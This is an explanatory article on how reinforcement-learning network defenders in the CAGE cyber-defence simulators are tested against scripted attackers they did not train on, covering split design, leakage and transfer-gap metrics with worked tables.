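# How learned network defenders perform against attackers they did not train on

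## Learned defenders and the scripted attackers they train against

A learned defender is a program that protects a computer network by choosing actions, such as wiping an infected machine. It learns which actions to choose through reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The resulting rule, called a policy, maps what the program can observe to its next action. In most learned defenders, the policy is a neural network. Researchers call the defender the blue agent and its opponent the red agent.

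The main argument for learned defenders is speed. An intrusion can spread across machines in minutes, and the staff who have to stop it work from alerts that are mostly noise. Some organisations already automate part of the response with playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known signature appears. A learned defender would replace these with learned rules. But in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) say they know of no learned defender in production. The evidence for learned defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small testbeds, because nobody can train a program against live intrusions on a working network.

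A simulator has to supply the attacker as well as the network. The attacker is usually scripted, meaning that it follows fixed code or fixed probabilities and does not learn. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 25 specialists, describes the usual task as defence against "one or more fixed-strategy adversaries". It warns that training against simplistic or predictable attackers produces brittle defenders. Real intruders do not follow a fixed script, so the value of a learned defender depends on how it performs against a held-out attacker, one that its developers used only for testing and not for training, tuning or model selection.

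### The defender's task in CAGE Challenge 2

Much of the research uses CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenge 2, released in April 2022 as part of a series of public competitions that run on a simulator named CybORG. The organisers describe it in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023). The simulated network supports a factory and has three subnets. The User subnet contains ordinary workstations, the Enterprise subnet contains the servers that support them, and the Operational subnet contains three hosts and the operational server the factory depends on.

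An episode is one run of the simulation, which here lasts 30, 50 or 100 steps. The attacker starts each episode with root access (full administrative control) on one workstation, and the defender cannot evict it from there. To do serious damage, the attacker must complete a chain of five actions: discover the machines on a subnet, scan one of them for services, exploit a weakness in a service, escalate to root and, on the operational server, run an action named Impact that disrupts the factory.

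The task is partially observable, so the defender sees only imperfect signs of this chain and of the network's true state. According to the developer guide in the Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus*, the observation consists of 52 bits, four for each of 13 machines. The four bits distinguish a quiet machine from one with a detected scan, an exploit in the previous step, an exploit in some earlier step, or a Remove action by the defender. Scans are always detected, and most exploits are detected with a probability of 95%. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) explains that there are also false alarms, because a simulated user population generates harmless activity that resembles an attack.

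The original software also has faults. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that the original detects exploits on certain machines much less often than intended, and that only some types of exploit reliably trigger the penalty. Scores from the original and repaired versions may therefore differ.

At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions, most of which combine an action type with a target machine.

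| Action | Effect | Limit or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Sweeps the whole network for malicious activity | Less detail than Analyse |
| Analyse | Shows for certain whether an attacker has exploited one machine | Uses up the step |
| Remove | Ends an attacker's ordinary user access on one machine | Fails once the attacker has root |
| Restore | Returns one machine to a clean state, even after the attacker has root | Costs 1 point each time |
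| Decoy | Sets up a false service on one machine; an exploit aimed at it normally fails | Each type works only on some machines |

Attacker and defender choose their actions at the same time, so a defender that waits for an alert is often one step late. Fixed rules settle conflicts between their actions. In the Alan Turing Institute's guide, Restore overrides an escalation on the same machine in the same step, but escalation overrides Remove, and an exploit overrides a simultaneous decoy or Restore.

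The reward at each step is zero or negative. Kiely and colleagues give it as

R = −0.1(h − 1) − v − r − 10i

where h is the number of ordinary hosts on which the attacker has root, v is the number of servers on which it has root, r is 1 if the defender used Restore in that step, and i is 1 if the attacker's Impact succeeded. The subtraction of 1 from h excuses the defender for the workstation that it cannot clean. The score is the sum over an episode, so the best possible score is 0. A successful Impact costs as much as ten Restores, and according to the developer guide the penalty recurs at every step until the defender restores the operational server.

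The organisers ran every submission against each of three attackers, for 1,000 episodes at each of the three episode lengths. Entrants could train against the same three attackers, so the ranking measures performance only against attackers that were available for training.

### The scripted attackers

B-line takes the quickest route to the operational server because its code contains the layout of the network. It compromises one workstation, then Enterprise0 or Enterprise1 (depending on the workstation), then Enterprise2, then the operational server. It never touches the three operational hosts.

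Meander starts without knowing the network's layout and tries to gain root on every machine in one subnet before it moves to the next. Its code ranks the available actions in a fixed order: Impact, subnet scan, host scan, escalation, exploit. Within each type, it takes the option that became available first. In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) recorded the first four steps of Meander and B-line, and described Meander as breadth-first and B-line as depth-first. The remaining attacker, Sleep, does nothing and is used to check that a defender leaves a healthy network alone.

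B-line's greater speed shows in the undefended loss, the penalty an attacker causes when the defender does nothing. In the organisers' baseline figures, which Wolk and colleagues reproduce, B-line causes a loss of 219 points in 30 steps and Meander only 39. By 100 steps Meander has largely caught up, with a loss of 972 points to B-line's 1,134. Training the defender removes nearly all of this loss. The first defender in the comparison by Kiely and colleagues lost about 14 points to B-line and 17 to Meander over 100 steps.

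The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of five countries, released the larger and more complicated *CAGE Challenge 4* in February 2024. Five defenders cooperate, each in charge of its own part of a military network whose machines vary at random between episodes. A Remove action takes three steps and a Restore takes five. The attacker can scan quickly, with a 75% chance of raising an alert, or slowly, with a 25% chance. Ordinary user activity has a 1% chance of raising a false alert. The defenders lose up to 10 points when users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker runs Impact. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator also deducts one point for every Restore, which the published penalty tables omit.

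In the scenario description, each red agent uses a randomly selected strategy, but the official evaluation runs every submission against one script, FiniteStateRedAgent, for 100 episodes of 500 steps. The script records how far it has progressed on each machine. It picks a machine, looks up that machine's state and draws the next action from a fixed table of probabilities. Rice and colleagues print the full table. These are its rows for machines on a subnet the attacker has not yet searched:

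| State of the machine | Next action and its probability |
|---|---|
| Known | Search the subnet 0.50, fast scan 0.25, quiet scan 0.25 |
| Scanned | Exploit 0.50, search the subnet 0.25, check for decoys 0.25 |
| User access gained | Escalate to root 0.50, search the subnet 0.50 |
| Root access gained | Search the subnet 0.50, Impact 0.25, degrade services 0.25 |

The random draws make every run different, which gives a defender more variety to learn from than B-line's single route. But the probabilities stay the same whatever the defender does.

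Research on learned defenders also uses CyberWheel and attack-graph simulators. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes CyberWheel as having a single defender and attack actions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques from real intrusions. Its attacker can be a script or a learned policy. Attack-graph simulators are more abstract. They represent an intrusion as movement through a graph whose nodes are levels of access and whose edges are exploits that lead from one level to another. The defender watches or blocks parts of the graph.

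### Why a new attacker is a new problem

Hicks and colleagues define the environment of a reinforcement-learning defender as everything except the defender itself, which means the machines, the users and the attacker. Masukawa and colleagues include the attacker in the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state of the network. They write it as T(s′ | s, a, c), where s is the current state, a is the defender's action, s′ is the next state and c is the attacker's code. During ordinary training against one script, c never varies, so the defender learns how the network behaves under that c and has no way to separate facts about the network from facts about the attacker.

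In *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) built a formal model of the challenge from its source code, with the attacker's strategy as a separate component. They proved that an optimal defender strategy exists in that model. Changing the attacker's strategy changes the model, and a defender strategy that was optimal in the old model is not guaranteed to be good in the new one.

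A change of c has two effects. It alters the dynamics, since the same defensive action in the same state now leads somewhere else. It also alters what an alert means. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the network is in state s after observation o is

P(s | o, c) ∝ P(o | s) · P(s | c)

The first factor on the right describes the sensors and can stay the same. The second describes how often this attacker brings the network into state s, so identical alerts can point to different hidden states when the attacker changes.

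An example from CAGE Challenge 2 shows both effects. Suppose the first alert in an episode is for a scan of the workstation User2. If every attack action succeeds and the defender does not interfere, the scripts continue as follows.

| Steps after the scan | B-line | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploits User2 | Scans another workstation |
| 2 | Escalates to root on User2 | Scans another workstation |
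| 3 | Scans Enterprise1 | Scans another workstation |
| 4 | Exploits Enterprise1 | Exploits User2, once no workstation remains to scan |

Against B-line, the exploit of User2 happens in the same step as the defender's reply, and the simulator gives the exploit precedence over a decoy or a Restore. A decoy on Enterprise1 is the better choice because the attacker needs three more steps to get there, while a decoy on User2 would be too late. Against Meander, a decoy on User2 is better because it will be in place before the exploit, and the defender can leave Enterprise1 until the attacker has worked through the workstations.

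Suppose one step has passed and no exploit alert has appeared on User2. If the attacker is B-line, either the exploit failed or the sensors missed it, so the defender has good reason to use a step on Analyse. If it is Meander, nothing has happened on User2 yet, and Analyse would be wasted there.

Trained defenders learn such differences. Kiely and colleagues found that one of the strongest entries relied on a single type of decoy, Femitter, against B-line, but spread many types across the network and used Restore more often against Meander. Femitter is the only decoy the developer guide lists for Enterprise1, which lies on B-line's route.

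Foley and colleagues point out that a defender can tell which attacker is present from a short sequence of observations, but not from a single one. Under their rule of thumb, if two different hosts are scanned within the first four steps, the attacker is Meander; otherwise, it is B-line or there is no attacker. The rule works because there are only two active scripts to tell apart. A defender that depends on it would treat any other attacker as one of those two. The transfer gap is the resulting loss in performance, measured against a specialist trained on the new attacker with the same method and budget.

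### Three meanings of "unseen"

Wolk and colleagues tested defenders on changed networks by altering operating systems and attack paths while keeping the same attackers, B-line and Meander. Changing the attacker is a separate test. Even when the network stays the same, researchers call an attacker "unseen" whether it differs slightly or greatly from the training attackers.

The smallest change to a scripted attacker is to give it new parameters. Rice and colleagues did this to the finite-state attacker and named the variant Wrecker. It has the same states and actions, but on an unsearched subnet the probability of an exploit against a scanned machine rises from 0.50 to 0.80, and the probability of escalation after user access rises from 0.50 to 0.90. It also returns more often to machines where it already has root. A defender trained on the stock version has already encountered all of these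 actions, but in different proportions.

A new strategy goes further, because it produces sequences of events that training did not contain. Meander keeps a list of the machines it has exploited and will not normally attack them again, even after the defender has cleaned them. Wolk and colleagues removed this restriction to create RandomMeander, which picks any known machine at random and so returns to machines it has lost. It also wastes turns on machines it still controls, and over 100 steps on an undefended network it causes a loss of 794 points, against 972 for Meander. RandomMeander is weaker by that measure, but a defender trained on Meander has no experience of an attacker that returns to cleaned machines.

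The last meaning is an attacker that adapts to the defender. Here c depends on the defender's policy, so retraining the defender also changes the attacker. Masukawa and colleagues built such an attacker, in which a language model plans new attacks from the logs of earlier runs against a working defender. Wrecker and RandomMeander, by contrast, are fixed before the test begins. A good score against a re-weighted script or a new fixed strategy is weak evidence that a defender would do well against an adaptive attacker, since nobody chose those attackers to exploit that defender's weaknesses.

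## Choosing which attackers to keep out of training

Fixed attackers are common in security research that uses reinforcement learning, although the main survey, *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), does not count them separately. It reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) to security. Of these, 23 (34.9%) completely failed to allow for change in the task, such as an attacker who adopts new methods, and 13 (19.7%) partly failed to. The other 30 either had a task that does not change or dealt with the change. Papers with this fault most often failed to account for the behaviour of other actors, and the survey's example is a fixed attacker in network defence.

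These percentages are only a rough guide to learned defenders, because just seven of the 66 papers concern autonomous network defence and the review left out work in which several agents learn at once. The reviewers also chose the milder rating when the evidence was ambiguous. There is less doubt about the remedy, which is to test defenders against more varied attackers. McFadden and colleagues recommend transfer tests against unseen strategies. Hicks and colleagues accept fixed attackers for early debugging, but they want simulators to support attackers that act randomly, switch strategy and adapt. Masukawa and colleagues attacked trained defenders and concluded that tests against static attackers miss much of a defender's brittleness.

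### The rules of a zero-shot test

A zero-shot test puts a defender against a held-out attacker without any further training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out general rules for such tests. They start from a family of related tasks. A context, c, picks out one task from the family and stays the same for a whole episode. The researcher chooses a training set and a test set of contexts, trains the policy π on the training set alone, and scores it by

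J(π) = average of R(π, c) over the contexts c in the test set

where R(π, c) is the expected total reward in context c. No data from the test contexts may enter training.

In network defence, the context (the c in the transition function) is the attacker's code. Kirk and colleagues left problems with several learning agents out of their survey, but they note that one can treat another player mathematically as part of the environment, which fits a scripted attacker that never learns. Their rules for zero-shot testing also let a policy use its memory of the current episode, so a test is still zero-shot if the defender identifies its attacker from the alerts, provided nobody retrains it.

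Fresh random seeds do not create a new attacker. The official evaluation of CAGE Challenge 4, for example, varies the network and the random draws but keeps the same attacker. According to Kirk and colleagues, testing on held-out seeds after training on the full range of seeds detects little besides memorisation. They also warn against testing in a single context, because developers can end up with a method that suits only that context.

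When a held-out attacker replaces the training attacker, everything else has to stay the same. In MiniCAGE, a lightweight copy of CAGE Challenge 2, McFadden and colleagues trained defenders that always moved before the attacker. These defenders lost an average of 17.2 points when tested in that order and 72.7 when the attacker moved first. If a held-out attacker came with a different turn order, a researcher could mistake the effect of turn order for a transfer gap.

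### What can differ between attackers

Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025), in *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, treat the choice of training and evaluation tasks as a design decision. They define a task as a pair (N, G). N covers how the network behaves, including its starting layout, ordinary users and attackers, and G covers the defender's goals. The defender has the same set of possible observations and actions in every task, so one policy can attempt them all. They want defenders to withstand attackers with different goals, such as ransomware or data theft, and, to a degree, different procedures. The table below breaks these differences down further.

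| What varies | Example | Defender habit it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Path and prior knowledge | The attacker has a map of the network, or has to search | Guarding only the machines on the training attacker's route |
| Speed and idle time | The attacker waits between actions | Treating a quiet spell as the end of the attack |
| Stealth of scanning | Quiet scans replace fast ones | Acting only after a scan alert |
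| Goal | The attacker steals data or keeps a foothold instead of disrupting services | Protecting only what the training attacker damaged |
| Return to lost footholds | The attacker re-enters a cleaned machine | Treating a cleaned machine as safe |
| Reaction to decoys | The attacker checks for decoys and avoids them | Relying on decoys to absorb exploits |
| Available techniques | A stolen password replaces a software exploit | Tying one kind of alert to one response |
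| Switching strategy mid-attack | A broad search turns into a direct strike | Settling early on one reading of the attacker |

An attacker's speed affects what a defender can see as well as how long it has to react. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender that combines fixed rules with a language model and runs on networks of real machines. Its detectors work in cycles, so an event that starts and finishes between two cycles may leave no trace. The paper cites an average of 29 minutes between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine, with a fastest case of 27 seconds.

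Slow attackers pose a different problem. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that a defender trained against automated attackers will meet a slower, human one. Hicks and colleagues point out that some intruders hold access for months or years before they act. An episode of a few hundred steps can include only a shortened version of that wait.

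Stealth and speed are hard to separate in CAGE Challenge 4. A quiet scan takes three steps, so an attacker that scans more quietly also advances more slowly.

An attacker kept out of training may have a goal that the reward doesn't cover. CAGE Challenge 4 has no penalty for theft, so an attacker that only copied files would barely lower the defenders' score, and a good score against it would mean little. The tester can count stolen files separately, but a defender trained under that reward had no reason to prevent theft, so its failure would be due to the reward as much as to the attacker.

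The attacker in BlueSTAR shows why defenders should be tested separately against attackers that return to footholds they have lost. If the defender ends the attacker's session, the attacker logs in again with the same stolen credential. If the credential stops working, it obtains an equivalent one, and if a path closes, it tries another. With fixed rules alone, the defender kept ending the session and the attacker kept logging back in. The language model broke this loop by acting against the credential. RandomMeander adds a simpler version of this behaviour to CAGE Challenge 2.

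An attacker that switches strategy can still follow the rule that the context stays fixed during an episode, if the tester treats the attacker's whole program as the context, including the condition that triggers the switch. The BlueSTAR attacker fits this description because it tries its fallbacks in a set order when something fails. Boboila and colleagues exclude attackers that study the defender's behaviour and adjust their technique to it.

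### Ways to divide the attackers

The simplest scheme is to train on attacker A and test on attacker B. McFadden and colleagues did this with B-line and Meander, as did *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The result applies only to that pair of attackers in that direction, and training on B and testing on A requires a separate experiment. If the defender fails, the test can't show why, because B-line and Meander differ in prior knowledge, path and speed. In CAGE Challenge 2, the scheme also uses both active attacker scripts, leaving none for tuning.

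With more attackers, a tester can train a defender once for each attacker, leaving that attacker out of training and then testing on it. The average result describes how well the training method handles an attacker left out of the same collection. It does not describe any single defender, since each run produces a different one. This test works poorly when two attackers are nearly the same. If the collection includes both Meander and RandomMeander, leaving out one keeps most of its behaviour in training.

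Leaving out a whole family avoids that problem. A family is a group of attackers that share code or a basic strategy, such as all variants of Meander. A good result is evidence that the defender can handle a new kind of scripted attacker, which neither of the simpler schemes can show. But simulators offer few families, so this conclusion may rest on one or two test cases.

When an attacker has adjustable parameters, the tester can also control how far the held-out attacker lies from the training attackers. If the training attackers wait before an action with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, an attacker with a probability of 0.4 tests interpolation (performance inside the range), while one with a probability of 0.9 tests extrapolation (performance beyond it). Kirk and colleagues add combinatorial interpolation, in which each value occurred in training but the combination did not. For example,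 a defender might have trained against slow attackers and quiet attackers, but never against one that was both.

They rank these tests by difficulty. The easiest is interpolation on a factor with a natural order, such as waiting time. New combinations that involve unordered factors, such as the attacker's goal, are harder. Extrapolation on an ordered factor is harder still, and a completely new value of an unordered factor is hardest. In 2021 they thought standard reinforcement learning was unlikely to extrapolate at all without help, such as prior knowledge, assumptions about what will vary, or adaptation during the test. They expected more variety in training to make any of these tests easier, but more episodes of the same tasks to help only up to a point.

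Testing a defender against a series of attackers, each less like the training attackers than the last, shows where its performance starts to fall, and not only whether it fails against a single very different attacker. Rice and colleagues built such a series between the stock script of CAGE Challenge 4 and Wrecker, mainly by raising the weight that the attacker gives to machines where it already has root.

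### How a split leaks

A defender can gain information about a held-out attacker without facing it in training, most obviously when that attacker shares code with one used in training. Wrecker runs on the stock script's code, and neither attacker exploits a machine before scanning it. Relying on that scan would not hurt a defender against Wrecker, but it could make the defender fail against an attacker that already knows which services each machine runs. Good results against a variant therefore support claims only about other variants of the same code.

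Choosing the final defender by its score on the test attackers is another leak. Developers save many checkpoints, or copies of the policy at different points in training, and often repeat the training with different random seeds. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP, a defender for CAGE Challenge 4, from scratch with three seeds. The average loss against the stock attacker ended at 190 points for the best seed and 317 for the worst. If a developer uses a held-out attacker to pick the best seed and then reports that same score, part of the score is luck.

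Settings that look minor can also leak information about a held-out attacker. KEEP's policy gives a probability for each action. With the released checkpoint, Rice and colleagues measured a loss of 187 points when the program drew its actions from those probabilities, and 552 when it always took the most probable one. A developer who chooses between the two modes by testing them on a held-out attacker has tuned the defender to that attacker.

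Developers can avoid tuning the defender to the held-out attackers by using a separate group of validation attackers for every choice of checkpoint, seed and setting. They run the held-out attackers only after making those choices. If they then change the defender because of the result, they need new held-out attackers for the next test.

Developers' knowledge of a held-out attacker is harder to keep out of the defender. For example, only someone who had studied both the B-line and Meander scripts could write Foley and colleagues' rule for recognising Meander by its early scans. If a developer trains a neural network only on B-line and then adds that rule to select a response, the complete defender contains a description of Meander even though the network never trained against it. A weaker form of the same problem arises when a developer reads the held-out attacker's code before deciding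 how many past alerts the defender should store. One safeguard is to have somebody else write the held-out attackers after the developers have frozen the defender.

### A worked example with the finite-state attacker

The finite-state attacker of CAGE Challenge 4 is convenient for a small test because its behaviour comes from a table of probabilities. Three parameters are enough to vary its speed, stealth and goal:

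- w is the probability that the attacker waits for a step instead of acting. The original table has no entry for waiting, so the tester adds one and multiplies all other probabilities by 1 − w.
- q is the share of scans that are quiet.
- g is the share of damaging actions that are Impact. The rest degrade services.

The stock script has w = 0, q = 0.5 and g = 0.5. For a known machine on an unsearched subnet, the new probabilities are:

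- wait: w
- search the subnet: 0.5(1 − w)
- quiet scan: 0.5(1 − w)q
- fast scan: 0.5(1 − w)(1 − q)

After the attacker gains root on such a machine, it chooses Impact with probability 0.5(1 − w)g and degrades services with probability 0.5(1 − w)(1 − g). The rows for subnets the attacker has already searched change in the same way.

The following design has four training attackers (T1 to T4) and three held-out attackers (H1 to H3).

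| Attacker | w | q | g | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Fast, loud, mostly degrades services |
| T2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Slow, quiet, mostly degrades services |
| T3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Slow, loud, mostly runs Impact |
| T4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Fast, quiet, mostly runs Impact |
| H1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Slow, quiet, mostly runs Impact |
| H2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Like T2, but much slower |
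| H3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Like T1, but does no damage before step 400 |

A loud attacker's scans raise an alert 65% of the time and a quiet attacker's 35%, because each attacker mixes fast scans, which the simulator detects 75% of the time, with quiet ones, which it detects 25% of the time. The stock script can serve as the validation attacker, since its settings lie within the training range but match none of the four training attackers. The defender passes if its transfer gap stays below a limit the tester set in advance. Measuring the gap requires a specialist defender for each held-out attacker, trained separately so that its data never reaches the defender under test.

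H1 tests the defender against an attacker that is slow, quiet and focused on Impact. No training attacker has all three traits, but the four training attackers include every pairing of speed with stealth, speed with goal, and stealth with goal. This is the mildest of the tests because each trait appears in training. A pass would suggest that the defender learned how to respond to each trait rather than memorising the four attackers.

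H2 tests whether the defender extrapolates to slower attackers. An attacker waits ten steps or more before an action about 0.1% of the time with w = 0.5 and about 35% of the time with w = 0.9. A pass would show that the defender still responds correctly after long silences that it almost never met in training. H2 waits an average of nine steps before each action, so it can take at most about 50 actions in a 500-step episode. It will do less damage than T2 even on an undefended network, so a low raw loss would not count as a pass.

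H3 has a different goal from the training attackers. Until step 400, whenever the table selects Impact or degrading services, H3 holds off and uses the time to gain root on more machines. All four training attackers start to do damage soon after they gain root, so a defender trained on them could learn to act only when services fail. Passing this test would show that the defender removes intruders that are not yet doing harm, but not that it can stop data theft or an intruder that waits for months.

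All seven attackers run on the same code and scan every machine before they exploit it. Passing all three tests therefore shows only that a defender can handle other settings of this script. To support a broader claim, the tester needs an attacker with independent code, such as one that starts with a map of the network, as B-line does.

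## Measuring the loss against an unseen attacker

A defender may lose more points to a held-out attacker than to its training attacker because the new attacker does things the defender never learned to handle, or because the new attacker is stronger and any defender would lose more to it. The raw score can't separate these explanations. Rice and colleagues measured about six times as much loss under Wrecker as under the stock script of CAGE Challenge 4, but they built Wrecker to reach root faster and do more damage once there. Part of that increase would probably remain even for a defender trained against Wrecker. Conversely, a weak held-out attacker can make a poor defender look robust.

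### The score matrix and the transfer gap

Let L(A, B) be the average loss per episode of a defender trained on attacker A and tested against attacker B. The loss is the negated reward, so lower is better. A train-by-test score matrix lists these losses, with one row for each training attacker and one column for each test attacker. The diagonal cells, such as L(A, A), hold the losses of specialists, which are defenders tested against the attacker they trained on. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes a simulator based on attack and defence graphs, uses the term "singleton testing" for testing a defender on the problem it trained on. Such a test can confirm that training converged, but not that the defender copes with change.

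The transfer gap from A to B is

G(A→B) = L(A, B) − L(B, B)

Both terms come from the same column, so both defenders face the same attacker and its strength affects both. It is more common to compare along a row and ask how much worse the defender does against B than against A. That increase has two parts:

L(A, B) − L(A, A) = [L(B, B) − L(A, A)] + [L(A, B) − L(B, B)]

The left bracket is how much harder one attacker is than the other when each faces its own specialist. The right bracket is the transfer gap. In both cases of the invented example below, a defender loses 20 points to A and 50 to B, but for different reasons.

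| Case | Loss of B's specialist to B | Increase from A to B | Part due to difficulty | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is mostly stronger | 45 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| B is mostly unfamiliar | 22 | 30 | 2 | 28 |

For a defender trained on several attackers, the row stands for the whole training set and the calculation stays the same.

Calculating how much worse a defender does against an unseen attacker requires results for defenders tested against the attacker they trained on. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* includes these results, since each defender trained on one attacker and then faced both B-line and Meander. *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2025) gives only the results against unseen attackers. A defender trained on Meander lost 15.93 points against B-line, and one trained on B-line lost 20.76 against Meander. These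 numbers do not show that training on Meander transfers better, because even a defender trained on Meander might lose more to it than a defender trained on B-line loses to B-line.

The idea of comparing a matrix's diagonal with its other entries predates this research. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied it to games in which two learning players had trained together. The researchers repeated the training several times and paired players from one run with their counterparts from another. They calculated the average proportional loss as (D − O)/D, where D is the average reward on the diagonal, which holds the pairs that trained together, and O is the average reward everywhere else. Even in a simple game where the players could see almost everything, the mixed pairs earned 34.2% less than the pairs that had trained together, and in the worst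 case they earned 71.7% less. Every run had used the same training conditions, so the players had become fitted to the partner they trained with.

A single average of this kind works less well for network defence. Attackers differ greatly in the damage they do, so the most destructive one dominates the average, and good results against the others can hide a complete failure against one attacker. Testers should publish the matrix itself and point out the worst cell in each row.

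The transfer gap also has weaknesses. It depends on how good the specialist is, so a badly trained specialist makes the gap small or even negative. If a method produced only defenders that did nothing, its gap would be zero against every attacker. Because the gap is measured in points, its size also depends on the penalties and the episode length.

### The share of the undefended loss that remains

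Dividing by the undefended loss puts attackers of different strength on one scale. If U(B) is the loss that B causes when the defender does nothing, the remaining share is

s(A, B) = L(A, B) / U(B)

A share of 0% means a perfect defence, and 100% means the defender did no better than taking no action. The transfer gap on the same scale is G(A→B) / U(B), which equals s(A, B) − s(B, B).

Calculating the share requires a run against every attacker in the test in which the defender does nothing. Rice and colleagues report such runs only for the stock attacker, so their figures are not enough to calculate the share that remains under Wrecker.

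Shares from episodes of different lengths are not comparable. In the CAGE Challenge 2 scores that Wolk and colleagues published, the remaining share for a defender named Tuned PPO against Meander falls from 20.5% to 2.3% as the episode gets longer. Tuned PPO is a single neural network trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Steps | Undefended loss to Meander | Loss with Tuned PPO | Remaining share |
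|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.31 | 8.06 | 20.5% |
| 50 | 267.60 | 12.60 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 972.43 | 22.82 | 2.3% |

With no defender, Meander does little damage until it reaches the valuable servers, and then the penalties mount at every step. The denominator therefore grows much faster than the numerator between step 30 and step 100, so the ninefold change in the ratio does not mean the defender becomes nine times better.

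A share can also exceed 100%, because the defender loses points for its own actions. In the same tests, a simple rule that used only Restore lost 44.29 points against Meander in 30 steps, which is 113% of the loss from doing nothing.

### A worked example with RandomMeander

These measures can give different results, as they do for RandomMeander, the variant of Meander that may attack machines it has already exploited. In 2022, in an early test against an unseen attacker, Wolk and colleagues ran six learned defenders against RandomMeander for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. All six had trained against both Meander and B-line, but not against RandomMeander.

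The table shows their published scores as losses. The percentages are calculated from those scores, and a negative change means the defender lost less to RandomMeander than to Meander.

| Defender | Loss to Meander | Loss to RandomMeander | Change in loss | Share left, Meander | Share left, RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 972.43 | 794.00 | −18.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Random actions | 566.41 | 428.16 | −24.4% | 58.2% | 53.9% |
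| Restore rule | 192.62 | 175.22 | −9.0% | 19.8% | 22.1% |
| HPPO | 57.89 | 42.08 | −27.3% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Tuned PPO | 22.82 | 37.54 | +64.5% | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| TL + Embedding | 24.31 | 26.95 | +10.9% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| Multi-Ensemble | 19.45 | 26.83 | +37.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Ensemble | 19.81 | 26.34 | +33.0% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Transfer Learning | 18.24 | 24.68 | +35.3% | 1.9% | 3.1% |

The paper reports a 10.6% improvement for the Restore rule, but the improvement calculated from its two scores is 9.0%. The other reported percentages match the scores.

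RandomMeander causes 18.3% less loss than Meander on an undefended network, but five of the six learned defenders lost more to RandomMeander than to Meander. Tuned PPO would have lost about 19 points to RandomMeander if it had held its loss at 2.3% of the undefended loss, but it lost about twice that.

The Restore rule reacts to the latest observation in a fixed way. Its raw loss fell against RandomMeander, but its remaining share rose from 19.8% to 22.1%. Unfamiliarity with the attacker can't explain the rise, because the rule involves no training. A likely explanation is that the undefended loss understates RandomMeander's strength, since its readiness to return to lost footholds helps only when a defender cleans machines.

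This makes the rule a useful control. Its share rose by about a tenth of its earlier value, while Tuned PPO's doubled and those of Transfer Learning and the two ensembles (groups of networks that vote on each action) rose by more than 60%. The difference suggests that much of the extra loss came from unfamiliarity with the attacker, but it does not prove this, because the rule is a much weaker defender and may respond differently to a change of attacker.

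HPPO, which uses one network to choose the action and another to choose the target, improved on both measures. Wolk and colleagues suggest that it was less closely fitted to each attacker's habits and may therefore be more robust. However, it had the worst score of the six against both Meander and RandomMeander. A poor starting score has less room to fall, so the change in a defender's score should always be reported with the score itself.

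Nobody trained a specialist on RandomMeander, so the transfer gap is unknown. If a Tuned PPO specialist trained on RandomMeander lost 35 points to it, the gap would be only 2.5 points. If it lost 20, the gap would be 17.5. Transfer Learning, a network trained on the two attackers in alternation, lost only 24.68 points to RandomMeander without any training against it, so at least 13 of the points that Tuned PPO lost were avoidable. The same two defenders were less than 5 points apart against Meander.

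It is unclear how much chance affected the RandomMeander results, because they have no confidence intervals and cover only one trained version of each defender. In their main tests, Wolk and colleagues found that most defenders' scores overlapped heavily from episode to episode, and that the variance stayed the same when they ran 5,000 episodes instead of 1,000. This is expected, since extra episodes make the average more precise but do not make individual episodes more alike. The competition organisers used a fixed random seed and obtained 95% confidence intervals of between ±0.59 and ±1.63 points. Even such narrow intervals would apply only to one trained network, and a second training run might have produced a different network.

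### Luck in testing and in training

Rice and colleagues measured both kinds of luck in CAGE Challenge 4. They mainly studied KEEP, a defender that draws its actions at random from its policy's probabilities. The official evaluation script fixes the random seed for the simulated environment but not for these draws, so the same defender can get a different score each time it faces the same 100 episodes.

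They ran KEEP four times on the same 100 episodes against the stock attacker, with different draws each time. They then compared how much the loss varied between repeats of one episode (a standard deviation of 59.4 points) with how much it varied between episodes (21.0 points). The part of the variance that comes from the repeats is

59.4² / (59.4² + 21.0²) ≈ 0.889

KEEP's own random choices therefore account for 88.9% of the variance, with a 95% interval from 71.6% to 99.8%. This figure includes how the attacker and the simulated users react to those choices, because one different action early on can change the rest of an episode. Excluding the five most variable episodes lowers the figure to 72.0%.

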